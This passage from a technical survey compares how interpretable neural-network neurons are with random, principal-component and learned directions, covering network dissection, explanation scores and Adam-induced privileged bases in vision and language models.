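If a direction marks 0.5 per cent of pixels without regard to a concept, its expected IoU can't exceed about 0.005, however common the concept is. The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times the IoU expected by chance. Because the procedure picks the best of 1,197 concepts, a few directions might still pass by luck, especially on rare concepts, but this is as true of random directions as of neurons.

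The cut-off also excludes some perfect detectors, whether they are neurons or random directions. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, so if grey covered more than an eighth of all pixels, a direction that marked only grey pixels would score below 0.04.

A neuron with a low IoU can also be a fairly good detector. In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, one VGG-16 neuron had an IoU of only 0.09 with aeroplanes, but a threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A direction that fails the cut-off may therefore still carry useful information about a concept, so the test can't show that rotation made the axes meaningless.

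These objections cast more doubt on the exact figure than on the direction of the result. The cause is also uncertain, because neurons tend to be active on fewer inputs than random mixtures are, and this sparsity might account for part of their advantage. The section on random controls discusses this possibility and the evidence from untrained networks.

### Can both findings be right?

The 2013 and 2017 results can both be true, although their conclusions seem to conflict. Szegedy and colleagues showed that some random directions have coherent top images, and Bau and colleagues showed that fewer random directions than neurons pass a numerical test.

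Olah and colleagues took this view in *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017). They mostly studied neurons by optimisation, starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step until it strongly activated the neuron. The same technique works for any direction. They wrote that their experience was "broadly consistent with both results", and that random directions often seemed interpretable but "at a lower rate than basis directions".

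This is an informed judgement from people who had looked at a great many neurons, not a measurement. They give no rates, and they hand-picked the random directions in their illustration, choosing ones that looked interpretable. They also didn't conclude that neurons are the right units. In the same article, they show a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and say they have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions or whether any particularly meaningful ones exist.

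### Newer vision models

AlexNet dates from 2012, and the result may not hold for later designs. In the closest repeat of the experiment, Godfrey and colleagues ran network dissection with gradual rotations on three networks trained on ImageNet. They had proved that ReLU singles out the neuron axes, so they expected neurons to have no special advantage in networks without ReLU.

ResNets suited this test. They consist of blocks that each add their output to their input. An ordinary ResNet-50 applies ReLU to the sum, but Godfrey and colleagues trained a version without this ReLU. They also tested a ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that has no activation function at that point either.

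| Network | Activation function after the sum | Interpretable units as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fall |
| Modified ResNet-50 | none | stay about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | rise |

The first row confirms the 2017 finding on a much deeper network. In the layers in the other two rows, a random direction is at least as likely as a neuron to match a concept, so the finding does not hold for every layer. Rotation also increased the number of interpretable units in a convolutional layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50.

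These results fit the theory well, with some complications. The two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units on any axes, so rotation had less room to lower the number. Godfrey and colleagues used existing weights for the ordinary ResNet-50 but trained the modified one themselves, so the two may differ in more than the missing ReLU. The theory also doesn't explain why rotation raised the number of interpretable units in ConvNeXt. If no axes are special, rotation should make no difference, but the rise suggests that the neuron axes were worse than typical directions. Godfrey and colleagues report this as a surprise and don't explain it.

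Bird's 2025 experiments, described earlier, also support the idea that the activation function matters. In several networks, Bird found "grandmother neurons", which respond to a single specific thing. However, Bird studied how activations align with axes and didn't repeat the comparison of concept-overlap scores.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the rotation test on vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses. Researchers who study the interpretability of these models have largely stopped testing neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers using directions from sparse autoencoders, on the grounds that individual neurons are often polysemantic. They criticise network dissection for using a fixed vocabulary, relying on neurons, and treating a match with a labelled concept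 as equivalent to interpretability. The criticism about neurons applies to how Bau's group ranked networks, but less to the method itself, which can score any direction.

Colin and colleagues instead measure interpretability by what people can do after seeing a direction's top images, heatmaps of where it is active, and a synthetic image that activates it. In one task, participants click on the part of a new image where they expect the direction to be active. In the other, they describe in their own words what the direction represents. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the six models' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. The comparison didn't include neurons or random directions, so these scores can't be used to judge which are easier to understand. But both tasks would work for any direction, and neither needs a fixed list of concepts, so they could be used to rerun the 2017 test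 without its most serious limitation.

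## Neurons against random directions in language models

For language models, researchers switched from network dissection to the explanation score, which uses written descriptions instead of a fixed list of concepts. Few studies have used it to compare neurons with random directions. The most striking advantage for the neuron axes appeared in the residual stream, where the architecture gives no reason to expect one.

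### How the explanation score works

The score comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Explain. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and find the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly. Show GPT-4 examples from these, with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
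2. Simulate. Give another copy of GPT-4 the description and some text, without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Correlate. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

If aₜ is the real activation on token t and sₜ the simulated one, the score is the ordinary correlation coefficient over all the tokens:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

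A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

A slightly wrong description can lower the score, as it did for a direction that Hoagy Cunningham found in a later experiment. GPT-4 described the direction as responding to the dollar sign, but in a stretch of text listing the prices £5.99, €6.99 and $9.99, its activation was about 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and zero on the other 11 tokens. A simulator that predicted activation only on the dollar sign would score 0.55 on these 14 tokens. A simulator given the description "currency symbols" would score 0.98 if it predicted equal activation on all three signs.

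The result also depends on which text goes into the second step. Researchers use short fragments, and they choose them in three ways.

| Fragments used for scoring | What produces a high score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating only | predicting which tokens are active within strongly activating text | ignores weak and moderate activations |
| Random only | predicting activity across ordinary text | a small sample may contain few strong activations |
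| Both together ("top-and-random") | predicting the active tokens, or just distinguishing the top fragments from the random ones | combines two different abilities in one number |

Random text is the better test in principle, because a description should cover everything a neuron does. But many neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample captures almost none of their activity, so most comparisons use the combined score.

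Bills and colleagues also replaced a neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones to see how much the model's output changed. This tests whether the description captures what affects the output, but it takes a lot of computation. They found correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly relied on that.

### Neurons and optimised directions in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

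A neuron can score low because it has no simple meaning or because GPT-4 missed the meaning. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, and it didn't understand many neurons that the researchers found interesting. Comparing neurons with random directions helps here, as it does with lenient human judges, because a weak explainer should lower the scores of random directions too.

Bills and colleagues started one experiment with random directions in layer 10, but then optimised them. They had GPT-4 explain a direction and simulate its activations, and scored the explanation by the correlation between the simulated and actual activations. When the simulated activations are held fixed, this correlation changes smoothly with the direction's weights, so the researchers could use its gradient to adjust the weights and raise the score. They then asked for a new explanation and repeated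 the process.

For a fixed set of predictions, the direction with the highest correlation is the one that linear regression would give:

v ∝ C⁻¹c,

where C is the covariance matrix of the layer's neurons and c lists each neuron's covariance with the predictions. So each adjustment moves the direction towards a linear detector for whatever GPT-4 has just described.

The optimised directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. Predictions that score 0.718 account for about half of the variance in activations, compared with about 2 per cent for those that score 0.147.

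The layer therefore contains directions that are much easier to describe than its typical neuron. But the optimisation had moved these directions towards GPT-4's descriptions, so the result doesn't show that neurons are less interpretable than random directions. About 1.5 per cent of neurons scored as high without optimisation. The experiment is better evidence for the view, discussed in the next section, that well-chosen directions are more interpretable than neurons.

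### MLP neurons in Pythia-70M

Cunningham made a more direct comparison in 2023, using Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The first test compared the neurons in one 2,048-neuron MLP layer with random directions and with three sets of directions that Cunningham fitted to the activations. One set came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Another came from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are least like a normal distribution. The third came from a sparse autoencoder.

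Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, later extended the comparison to more layers. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, found the 20 with the highest activations, and showed five of them to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 then simulated the direction on five other top fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. (They couldn't use GPT-4 for this step because its public interface didn't supply the token probabilities that the method needs.)

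In the first test, neither PCA nor ICA directions scored higher than the MLP neurons, even though Cunningham scored the leading principal components, which should have favoured PCA. About the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the later ones were no better than neurons. The sparse autoencoder's directions scored higher than both the neurons and the random directions. Giving the random directions a similar activation cut-off made no noticeable difference.

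The comparison between MLP neurons and random directions got much less attention. Cunningham and colleagues chart average scores for both, but in their discussion they compare each only with the learned directions. They say that many learned directions in the MLP layers were more interpretable than neurons, though training there had "mixed success" because many of the autoencoder's directions never became active.

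Small samples also limit what these experiments could detect. The first test used between 40 and 150 directions per set, with 150 in the paper's main comparison. Individual scores vary widely. The first five learned directions that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, a standard deviation of about 0.28. If neurons and random directions varied as much, a comparison of 150 of each could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.06 or more, and a comparison of 40 of each only a gap of about 0.12 or more. Neurons in GPT-2 XL's layer 10 averaged only 0.147, so the experiments could easily miss a real advantage.

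### A surprise in the residual stream

Cunningham also ran the test on Pythia-70M's residual stream at layer 2. The coordinates scored much higher than random directions, and their top-and-random scores were higher than those of the MLP neurons. The sparse autoencoder's directions scored no higher on average than the coordinates. There was little reason to expect the coordinates to do well, since no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time.

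Scoring the top and random fragments separately changed the results. The learned directions scored higher than all the others, including the coordinates, on each kind of fragment. Many coordinates had high correlations over all ten fragments together but little or no correlation within any one fragment.

This seems to be because some coordinates stay high for a whole stretch of text. A few, for example, had high activations throughout passages made up largely of numbers. From the description "numeric values, sequences, and lists", a simulator can predict higher activations for such a passage than for a random one. It can then get a good combined score even if it is quite wrong about which tokens within the passage have the highest activations. Cunningham chose the top fragments by their average activation, which would also have favoured passages like these.

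Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives a formula that separates the two parts of the score:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term measures how well the simulated activations track the real ones within fragments, where r_w is the correlation between the two after subtracting each fragment's average from both. The second term measures how well they track differences between fragments, where r_b is the correlation between the real and simulated fragment averages. Here η² is the share of variance in the real activations that comes from differences between fragment averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations.

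Suppose that a simulator predicts one constant value for every token in a fragment. It then has no success within fragments, and its score is r_b η. The most it can score is η. Two invented directions show how much this limit can vary:

| | Active throughout a passage | Active on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Five top fragments | average 8, standard deviation 1 | 10 on 4 of 64 tokens, otherwise 0 |
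| Five random fragments | average 2, standard deviation 1 | 10 on 1 of 64 tokens, otherwise 0 |
| Best score without predicting any individual token | 0.95 | 0.12 |

That same simulator would be useless for both directions on the top fragments alone. The first direction can therefore get a high combined score even if the simulator can't predict at all how its activation changes from token to token.

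The problem extends beyond the residual stream. Chen sampled 400 of GPT-2 XL's MLP neurons and found that their η averaged 0.288, whereas GPT-4's simulations had scored 0.160. So someone who knew only each fragment's average activation could have beaten GPT-4. Chen also had a newer model, Jev, simulate the neurons from GPT-4's explanations. Jev scored 0.197, but about 0.027 of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from differences between fragments. The explanations did matter, since Jev's score fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the neurons.

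The residual-stream result is still more than an artefact. Learning that a coordinate follows the kind of passage the model is reading is informative, and random directions showed this pattern less strongly. A rough calculation suggests a possible reason. Suppose that one of the stream's 512 coordinates varies with the topic of the passage and has five times the standard deviation of each of the others. That coordinate supplies only about 5 per cent of the variance in a typical random direction, so a perfect description of it would score 1 on the coordinate itself but only about 0.22 on the random direction.

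However, this advantage may not be robust. In the later paper, Cunningham and colleagues write that they did not find residual-stream coordinates any more interpretable than random directions. They don't discuss why the earlier result was different. The remark comes in an appendix on scores from random fragments alone, which the contrast between top and random fragments can't raise. Results from BERT's final layer agree with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that annotators found patterns in the top examples for 80 per cent of coordinates and 82 per cent of random directions.

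A direction can seem clear from its strongest activations and still be hard to describe. In the later paper, Cunningham and colleagues searched for the residual coordinate that best represented apostrophes, excluding a few with extreme values. Apostrophes made up a large share of its strongest activations but a very small share of its moderate and weak ones. The description "apostrophes" might work well for the fragments that activate the coordinate most strongly, but it would explain little of its behavior in ordinary text.

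### The optimiser as a possible cause

If residual-stream coordinates stand out from random directions, the cause must be something other than the architecture. In their 2023 study of the stream, described earlier, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah followed up Tim Dettmers's discovery that a few coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. After their kurtosis test, they looked for the cause by ruling out candidates.

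The first possible cause of the extreme values was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block reads it and treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all directions the same, and the extreme values remained. The second was rounding error, since computers store each coordinate with limited precision. The researchers rotated a trained model's weights so that it used different axes, and its loss barely changed.

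Elhage and colleagues then trained models with a rotation built in between the residual stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had no unusual coordinates, but they reappeared along the axes in which the layers did their calculations. In the other model, each reading or writing step had its own rotation, and the unusual coordinates almost vanished. They thus seem to arise when many layers share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimiser was the cause, but said they had not shown this conclusively.

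Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first training step, this makes every weight change by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. For two weights with gradients of 3 and 1, Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), whereas plain gradient descent's is proportional to (3, 1).

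The same weights can also be described using axes A and B from the two-neuron example, which lie at 45 degrees to the originals. The gradient is then (2.83, −1.41) and Adam's step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Adam now moves only the first weight, even though the problem is the same. Gradient descent would again give (3, 1) in the original axes.

*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up study, confirmed the suspicion in a model with 12 million parameters. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the model's activations rose above 100 when it was trained with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

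More recent work supports the link. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make models easier to compress, cites evidence that outliers become rarer when Adam adapts less to individual weights. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed exactly the same function, but with the weights inside one model's attention heads rotated relative to the other's. The two models remained indistinguishable when trained with gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine their attention patterns differed by 56 per cent. They did not diverge under a version of Adam that uses one scaling factor for all the weights.

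The choice of axes can also affect how well training works. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the whole parameter space. Elhage and colleagues saw no loss in performance, but they made a much more limited change, rotating only what passed between the residual stream and the layers. Maes and colleagues also found some structured rotations that did no harm or even helped.

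There is good evidence that Adam makes some residual-stream coordinates statistically unusual, but it is less clear whether Adam makes them easier to interpret. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, at most about 5 per cent of the coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values. Cunningham found high combined scores for many coordinates in Pythia-70M, probably too many for the outliers alone to explain. Basis dependence also does not explain why Adam would align particular concepts with particular coordinates, and the follow-up study leaves that mechanism open. Comparing explanation scores in copies of a model trained with Adam and with gradient descent would be a more direct test, but the follow-up measured only kurtosis.

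### Searching for known concepts in GPT-2 medium

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, started with a concept and looked for the direction that best detects it, whereas the explanation score starts with a direction and requires a description of it. The study used GPT-2 medium and 12 concepts, such as whether a token is an adverb, a plural noun or a repeat of an earlier token.

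For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens that matched it and 5,000 that didn't. Kearney used half the sample to choose a threshold for each direction and the other half to test how accurately that threshold separated the two groups. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The score for each set of directions was that of its best direction, so the test measures whether a set contains a good detector rather than how good its typical direction is.

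Kearney compared six sets of directions in the residual stream or in what the blocks read from it and add to it. One set was the stream's coordinates. Another was the input weights of the MLP neurons, which are the directions the neurons read from the stream. The activation along one of these directions is essentially the neuron's value before the nonlinearity. A third set was the neurons' output weights, the directions along which they write. The other three sets were the singular vectors of the input weights, the output weights and the hidden states. Singular vectors are perpendicular directions that capture the main patterns in a matrix.

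The input weights did best on most concepts. The table shows three concepts, tested on the stream just after layer 5's attention block.

| Set | Directions in set | Repeated token | Second-to-last token in sentence | Third-to-last token in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input weights | 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| MLP output weights | 4,096 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Stream coordinates | 1,024 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
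| Singular vectors of input weights | 1,024 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Singular vectors of output weights | 1,024 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Singular vectors of hidden states | 1,024 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Kearney took the result as support for the theory that the nonlinearity makes MLP neurons a privileged basis. In these examples, the residual stream's coordinates, which have no such nonlinearity, did about as well as the singular vectors.

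However, the sets differ in size, and the two largest generally came first and second. A larger set is more likely to contain a good detector by chance. If accuracies within a set followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,024 would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 4,096 about 3.6. For repeated tokens, this difference would raise the best score from 0.62 to only about 0.63, far short of 0.94. For the third-to-last token, it would explain a good part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.64. Set size would matter more if the real distribution had heavier tails, which it could.

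The input and output weights make a fairer comparison, since there are 4,096 of each. The input weights did better on all three concepts, though the output weights were ahead in a few layers. Kearney had not expected the output weights to do so well, because no nonlinearity directly follows them. This may be partly because many neurons write along nearly the same direction they read, or its exact opposite, which strengthens or erases information already in the stream.

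The study didn't test random directions. Including 4,096 of them would have controlled for set size and shown whether the neurons' input weights do better than chance. Judging by the results for singular vectors and coordinates, random directions would probably have done much worse on repeated tokens, but this is a guess. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a neuron is easy to interpret, because it might also respond to things the test didn't examine.

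### Larger and newer models

Few studies have directly compared neurons with random directions in larger language models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly compared neurons with learned directions, or learned directions with random ones.

Arora and colleagues' circuit comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, described earlier, comes closest to a rotation test, because each of the MLP's output coordinates is a weighted mixture of its neurons. But the model learned those weights, so the mixtures are not random, and there are fewer output coordinates than neurons. The study also measured how many units a circuit needs, not how easily people can understand each unit.

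*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the interpretability of neurons and transcoder features in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder is a learned replacement for an MLP layer that uses only a few active features at a time. The test measures how well one can distinguish examples that activate one unit from examples that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

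The design of Gemma 3 and many other recent models makes the older tests harder to repeat. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two linear projections of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign corresponds to different input directions. In that study, Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two features, one for each sign. A test that looked only at the highest activations would miss the negative feature. A fair comparison would also have to split the random directions by sign.

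Random controls have become more common for sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted either the autoencoders' directions or their activation patterns to random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This suggests that current scores may distinguish poorly between meaningful and arbitrary directions, although the experiment doesn't compare neurons with random directions.

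The newer scoring methods also have flaws. In one popular method, called fuzzing, a language model is given text with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen found that, in stored tests of GPT-2 small, the examples that should not fit usually had more marks than those that should. A rule that ignored the explanation and only compared an example's number of marks with the number used for non-fitting examples was right 96.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of example, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models. The number of marks depends on how many tokens activate the direction, which can differ between neurons and random directions. A fuzzing comparison between them would therefore need to use the same pattern of marks in fitting and non-fitting examples.

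## The case that learned directions are more interpretable than both

A neuron can be easier to interpret than a random direction and still be a poor unit to study. If a layer stores its features in superposition, most of them lie along directions that mix several neurons, and a researcher who knew those directions would learn more from them than from the neurons. Supporters of this position look for better directions by fitting them to the trained network's activations, for example with principal components, clustering or a sparse autoencoder.

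### Compatibility with the rotation test

The 2017 rotation test doesn't count against this position, because Zhou and colleagues compared neurons only with typical directions, not with the best ones.

Suppose that in a layer of 256 neurons, the best direction for detecting dogs is an equal mix of three neurons. Each of those neurons has a cosine of 0.58 with that direction and would probably be a mediocre dog detector. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with the best direction, and the chance of reaching even 0.5 is less than one in 10¹⁷. A rotation test on this layer would show that neurons are more interpretable than random directions, but it would not find the dog direction, which is more interpretable than both.

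Finding such directions takes a search, which can make the comparison unfair. Bills and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that scored far above the neurons, but they had optimised the directions for that same score. The comparison is more informative when directions are fitted by one criterion and judged by another.

### Combinations of filters

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the same labelled concepts as network dissection. For each concept, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer, so that the weighted combination would pick out the image regions with that label. For most concepts, the combination did this better than the best single filter, and many filters contributed to several concepts.

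This suggests that networks spread concepts over many filters, but the comparison was biased towards combinations of filters. A single filter is a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so a well-fitted combination should rarely do worse than a single filter. A purely linear fit would also find the same direction whether it started from the neurons or from randomly rotated axes. It therefore measures what information a layer contains, but provides little evidence of how the neurons divide that information. The later vision studies mostly fitted directions without labels.

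### The forced-choice test

Several of these studies rely on a test that Judy Borowski and colleagues devised and Roland Zimmermann and colleagues applied to a wider range of image classifiers in 2023. On each trial, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely activate it. The participant has to pick which of two new images also strongly activates the neuron, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time.

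The test has no fixed list of concepts, so a neuron that responds to something without a name can still score well. Participants also have to apply the pattern to a new image, which is harder than finding a theme in images they have already seen. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, its nine images will include both, and the right answer will be less obvious.

Neurons do fairly well on this test. In Zimmermann's experiment, participants chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time for ResNet50, so a better set of directions could raise the score by at most about 17 percentage points.

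### Clusters of activations in a ResNet50

Human experiments are expensive (Zimmermann's cost $12,000), so Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity. Their interpretability index takes the M images that most strongly activate a direction u and adds up how similar they are to one another:

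II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here xⱼ and xₖ are two of the top images, and M is 5. (Dividing by the number of pairs would give a true average but only change the scale.) A direction scores well if its top images look alike. Most of the analysis used LPIPS to measure similarity, which compares how a pretrained image network responds to two images.

Klindt and colleagues checked whether LPIPS resembles human judgement by using it to answer the trials in Zimmermann's test. On each trial, their program chose the new image closest to any of the nine strongly activating ones. They then measured how well its choices matched those of the human participants, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest in the early layers of ResNet50, at 0.71, and weaker in later layers. They therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10,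 a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

They looked for better directions with K-means, which sorts activation vectors into K groups and gives each group a centre. Each centre is a direction in activation space. The K-means directions scored higher on the index than the neurons and than directions from principal components, independent components and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's directions came second, also ahead of the neurons. The result was about the same with 128, 256 or 512 groups.

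Klindt and colleagues took this as consistent with superposition. But 256 well-chosen directions could beat 256 neurons just because the neurons weren't aligned with the features, as with axes A and B in the two-neuron layer. The 512-group result is more suggestive, since a 256-dimensional space can't hold 512 perpendicular directions. Some of the 512 could be near-duplicates, though, which would score just as well as distinct features.

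A more basic worry is that K-means groups images with similar activations, and the index gives higher scores to directions whose images look similar. In an early layer, similar activations may mostly reflect similar colours and textures. When Klindt and colleagues ran the automated forced-choice test with three kinds of similarity, the clusters' advantage over neurons was largest for average colour and smallest for class labels. The clusters also beat the neurons in an untrained copy of the network. Training did change what the images had in common. Colour was the best predictor of the untrained network's responses, and class labels became better predictors after training. So a trained network's clusters reflect some learning, but their advantage over neurons doesn't depend on it.

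Another of their experiments brings the second and third positions together. They added the standardised activations of every pair of neurons in the layer and compared the sum with the better of the two:

synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Most pairs had negative synergy, so mixing two neurons usually made them harder to interpret. This fits the rotation test, in which even partial mixing reduced the number of detectors. However, a good fraction of the pairs were more interpretable than either neuron alone. The neurons with the lowest scores had the most to gain from mixing, and those with high scores gained little. So even in a layer where neurons are more interpretable than most mixtures, some mixtures can be more interpretable than the neurons.

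Interpretability also seems to fall quickly as one moves away from a good direction. Klindt and colleagues computed the index at small steps between one K-means centre and another. It was high at both centres and dropped sharply in between.

### Principal components in AlexNet

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The 2013 and 2017 experiments had both studied neurons in the same network.

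Dey and colleagues also changed what people had to judge. For each neuron or component, they picked points along its axis and showed image patches whose activations lay close to each point, in a row running from one end of the axis to the other. Participants saw the row twice, once in the right order and once shuffled, and had to choose the one that changed coherently from left to right. Dey and colleagues argue that if people can't tell which row is shuffled, they can't be interpreting the axis.

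Across 22 participants, the principal components were easier on average in every layer. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

The components also described the layer more compactly than the neurons did. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in activations. Dey and colleagues needed 2,782 neurons to account for the same share, even when they started with the neurons that varied most. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

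Principal components capture the most variance with the fewest axes because the method chooses them to do so. The layer has 4,096 neurons, and a random set of perpendicular axes would on average need about 80 per cent of its axes, or 3,277, to reach the same share of the variance. It would need fewer if the axes were sorted by variance. By this measure, the neurons look much more like random directions than like principal components.

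The user study may have favoured the components for a similar reason. A single neuron accounts for very little of the layer's variance, so moving along its axis changes the activation vector only slightly, and the patches closest to each point may be nearly the same along the whole axis. Moving along a leading component changes the vector far more. The neurons' rows could therefore look disordered even if each neuron had a clear meaning at high activations. A forced-choice test of the same components and neurons would help settle this.

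Principal components don't suit the superposition explanation particularly well either. They are always perpendicular, and a layer can't have more of them than it has neurons, so they can't separate features that share dimensions. Perhaps only the leading ones are useful, as in Pythia-70M, and Dey and colleagues limit their claim to the most important components.

### Human tests of dictionary directions

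*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised for publication in 2026) reports the largest human comparison, with 16,835 responses from 481 people. Each participant saw only neurons or only learned directions and completed 40 forced-choice trials after a practice session.

The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation. Put a layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row per image. The method looks for matrices Z and D, with no negative entries, such that

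A ≈ ZDᵀ.

Each column of D is a direction, and the columns together are called a dictionary. Z records how much of each direction each image contains.

Colin and colleagues matched each neuron with one learned direction. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most strongly, fitted ten directions to the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the chosen direction should represent whichever is more common among its top images. They did this for 80 neurons across 43 layers of ResNet50 and 80 across 11 layers of VGG16.

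Their first experiment revealed a flaw in the test. If all the strongly activating images show objects and the weakly activating ones show monkeys, a participant can get the right answer by avoiding the monkey, without working out what the neuron responds to. For the second and third experiments, they chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. They used ImageNet's labels and, where those weren't enough, broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

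| Network | Contrast images | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | weakly activating | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | weakly activating, matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | weakly activating, matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Matching the categories nearly doubled the gap for ResNet50, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, which suggests that the shortcut had hidden some of the neurons' ambiguity. With matching, participants made 37 per cent fewer mistakes on learned directions than on neurons, but they still chose correctly on about three quarters of the neuron trials.

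In both networks, the learned directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no clear trend. Colin and colleagues also checked that the learned directions mattered to the network by estimating how sensitive its outputs were to each one. They mattered about as much as their matched neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

The choice of unit also changed which network looked more interpretable. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equal when participants judged neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead when they judged learned directions. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 uses more superposition. To support this, they measured how closely each learned direction d follows a single neuron's axis in a layer with p neurons:

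alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. A single neuron scores 1, and an equal mixture of all the neurons scores 0. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

For comparison, in a layer of 256 neurons, an equal mixture of 100 neurons would score 0.40 and a random direction would score about 0.21. So the learned directions were mixtures of neurons, but noticeably closer to the neuron axes than random directions are.

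Part of that closeness comes from the method. K-means and principal component analysis depend only on distances and angles between activation vectors, so they would find the same directions in a randomly rotated layer. Non-negative factorisation would not, because it needs activations that are never negative, which ReLU guarantees along the neuron axes but not along rotated ones. Colin and colleagues chose it partly for this reason. The directions that beat the neurons in their experiments therefore depend partly on the neuron basis.

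Colin and colleagues looked through the matched trials and concluded that the category control had worked only partially. They also fitted each dictionary to the images that most strongly activated one neuron. A dictionary fitted to all of the layer's activity might contain directions that are harder to read, and they leave that to future work. They didn't test random directions, so the results can't show how far the neurons' 76 or 77 per cent exceeds what an arbitrary direction would achieve.

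### Blinded ratings in a language model

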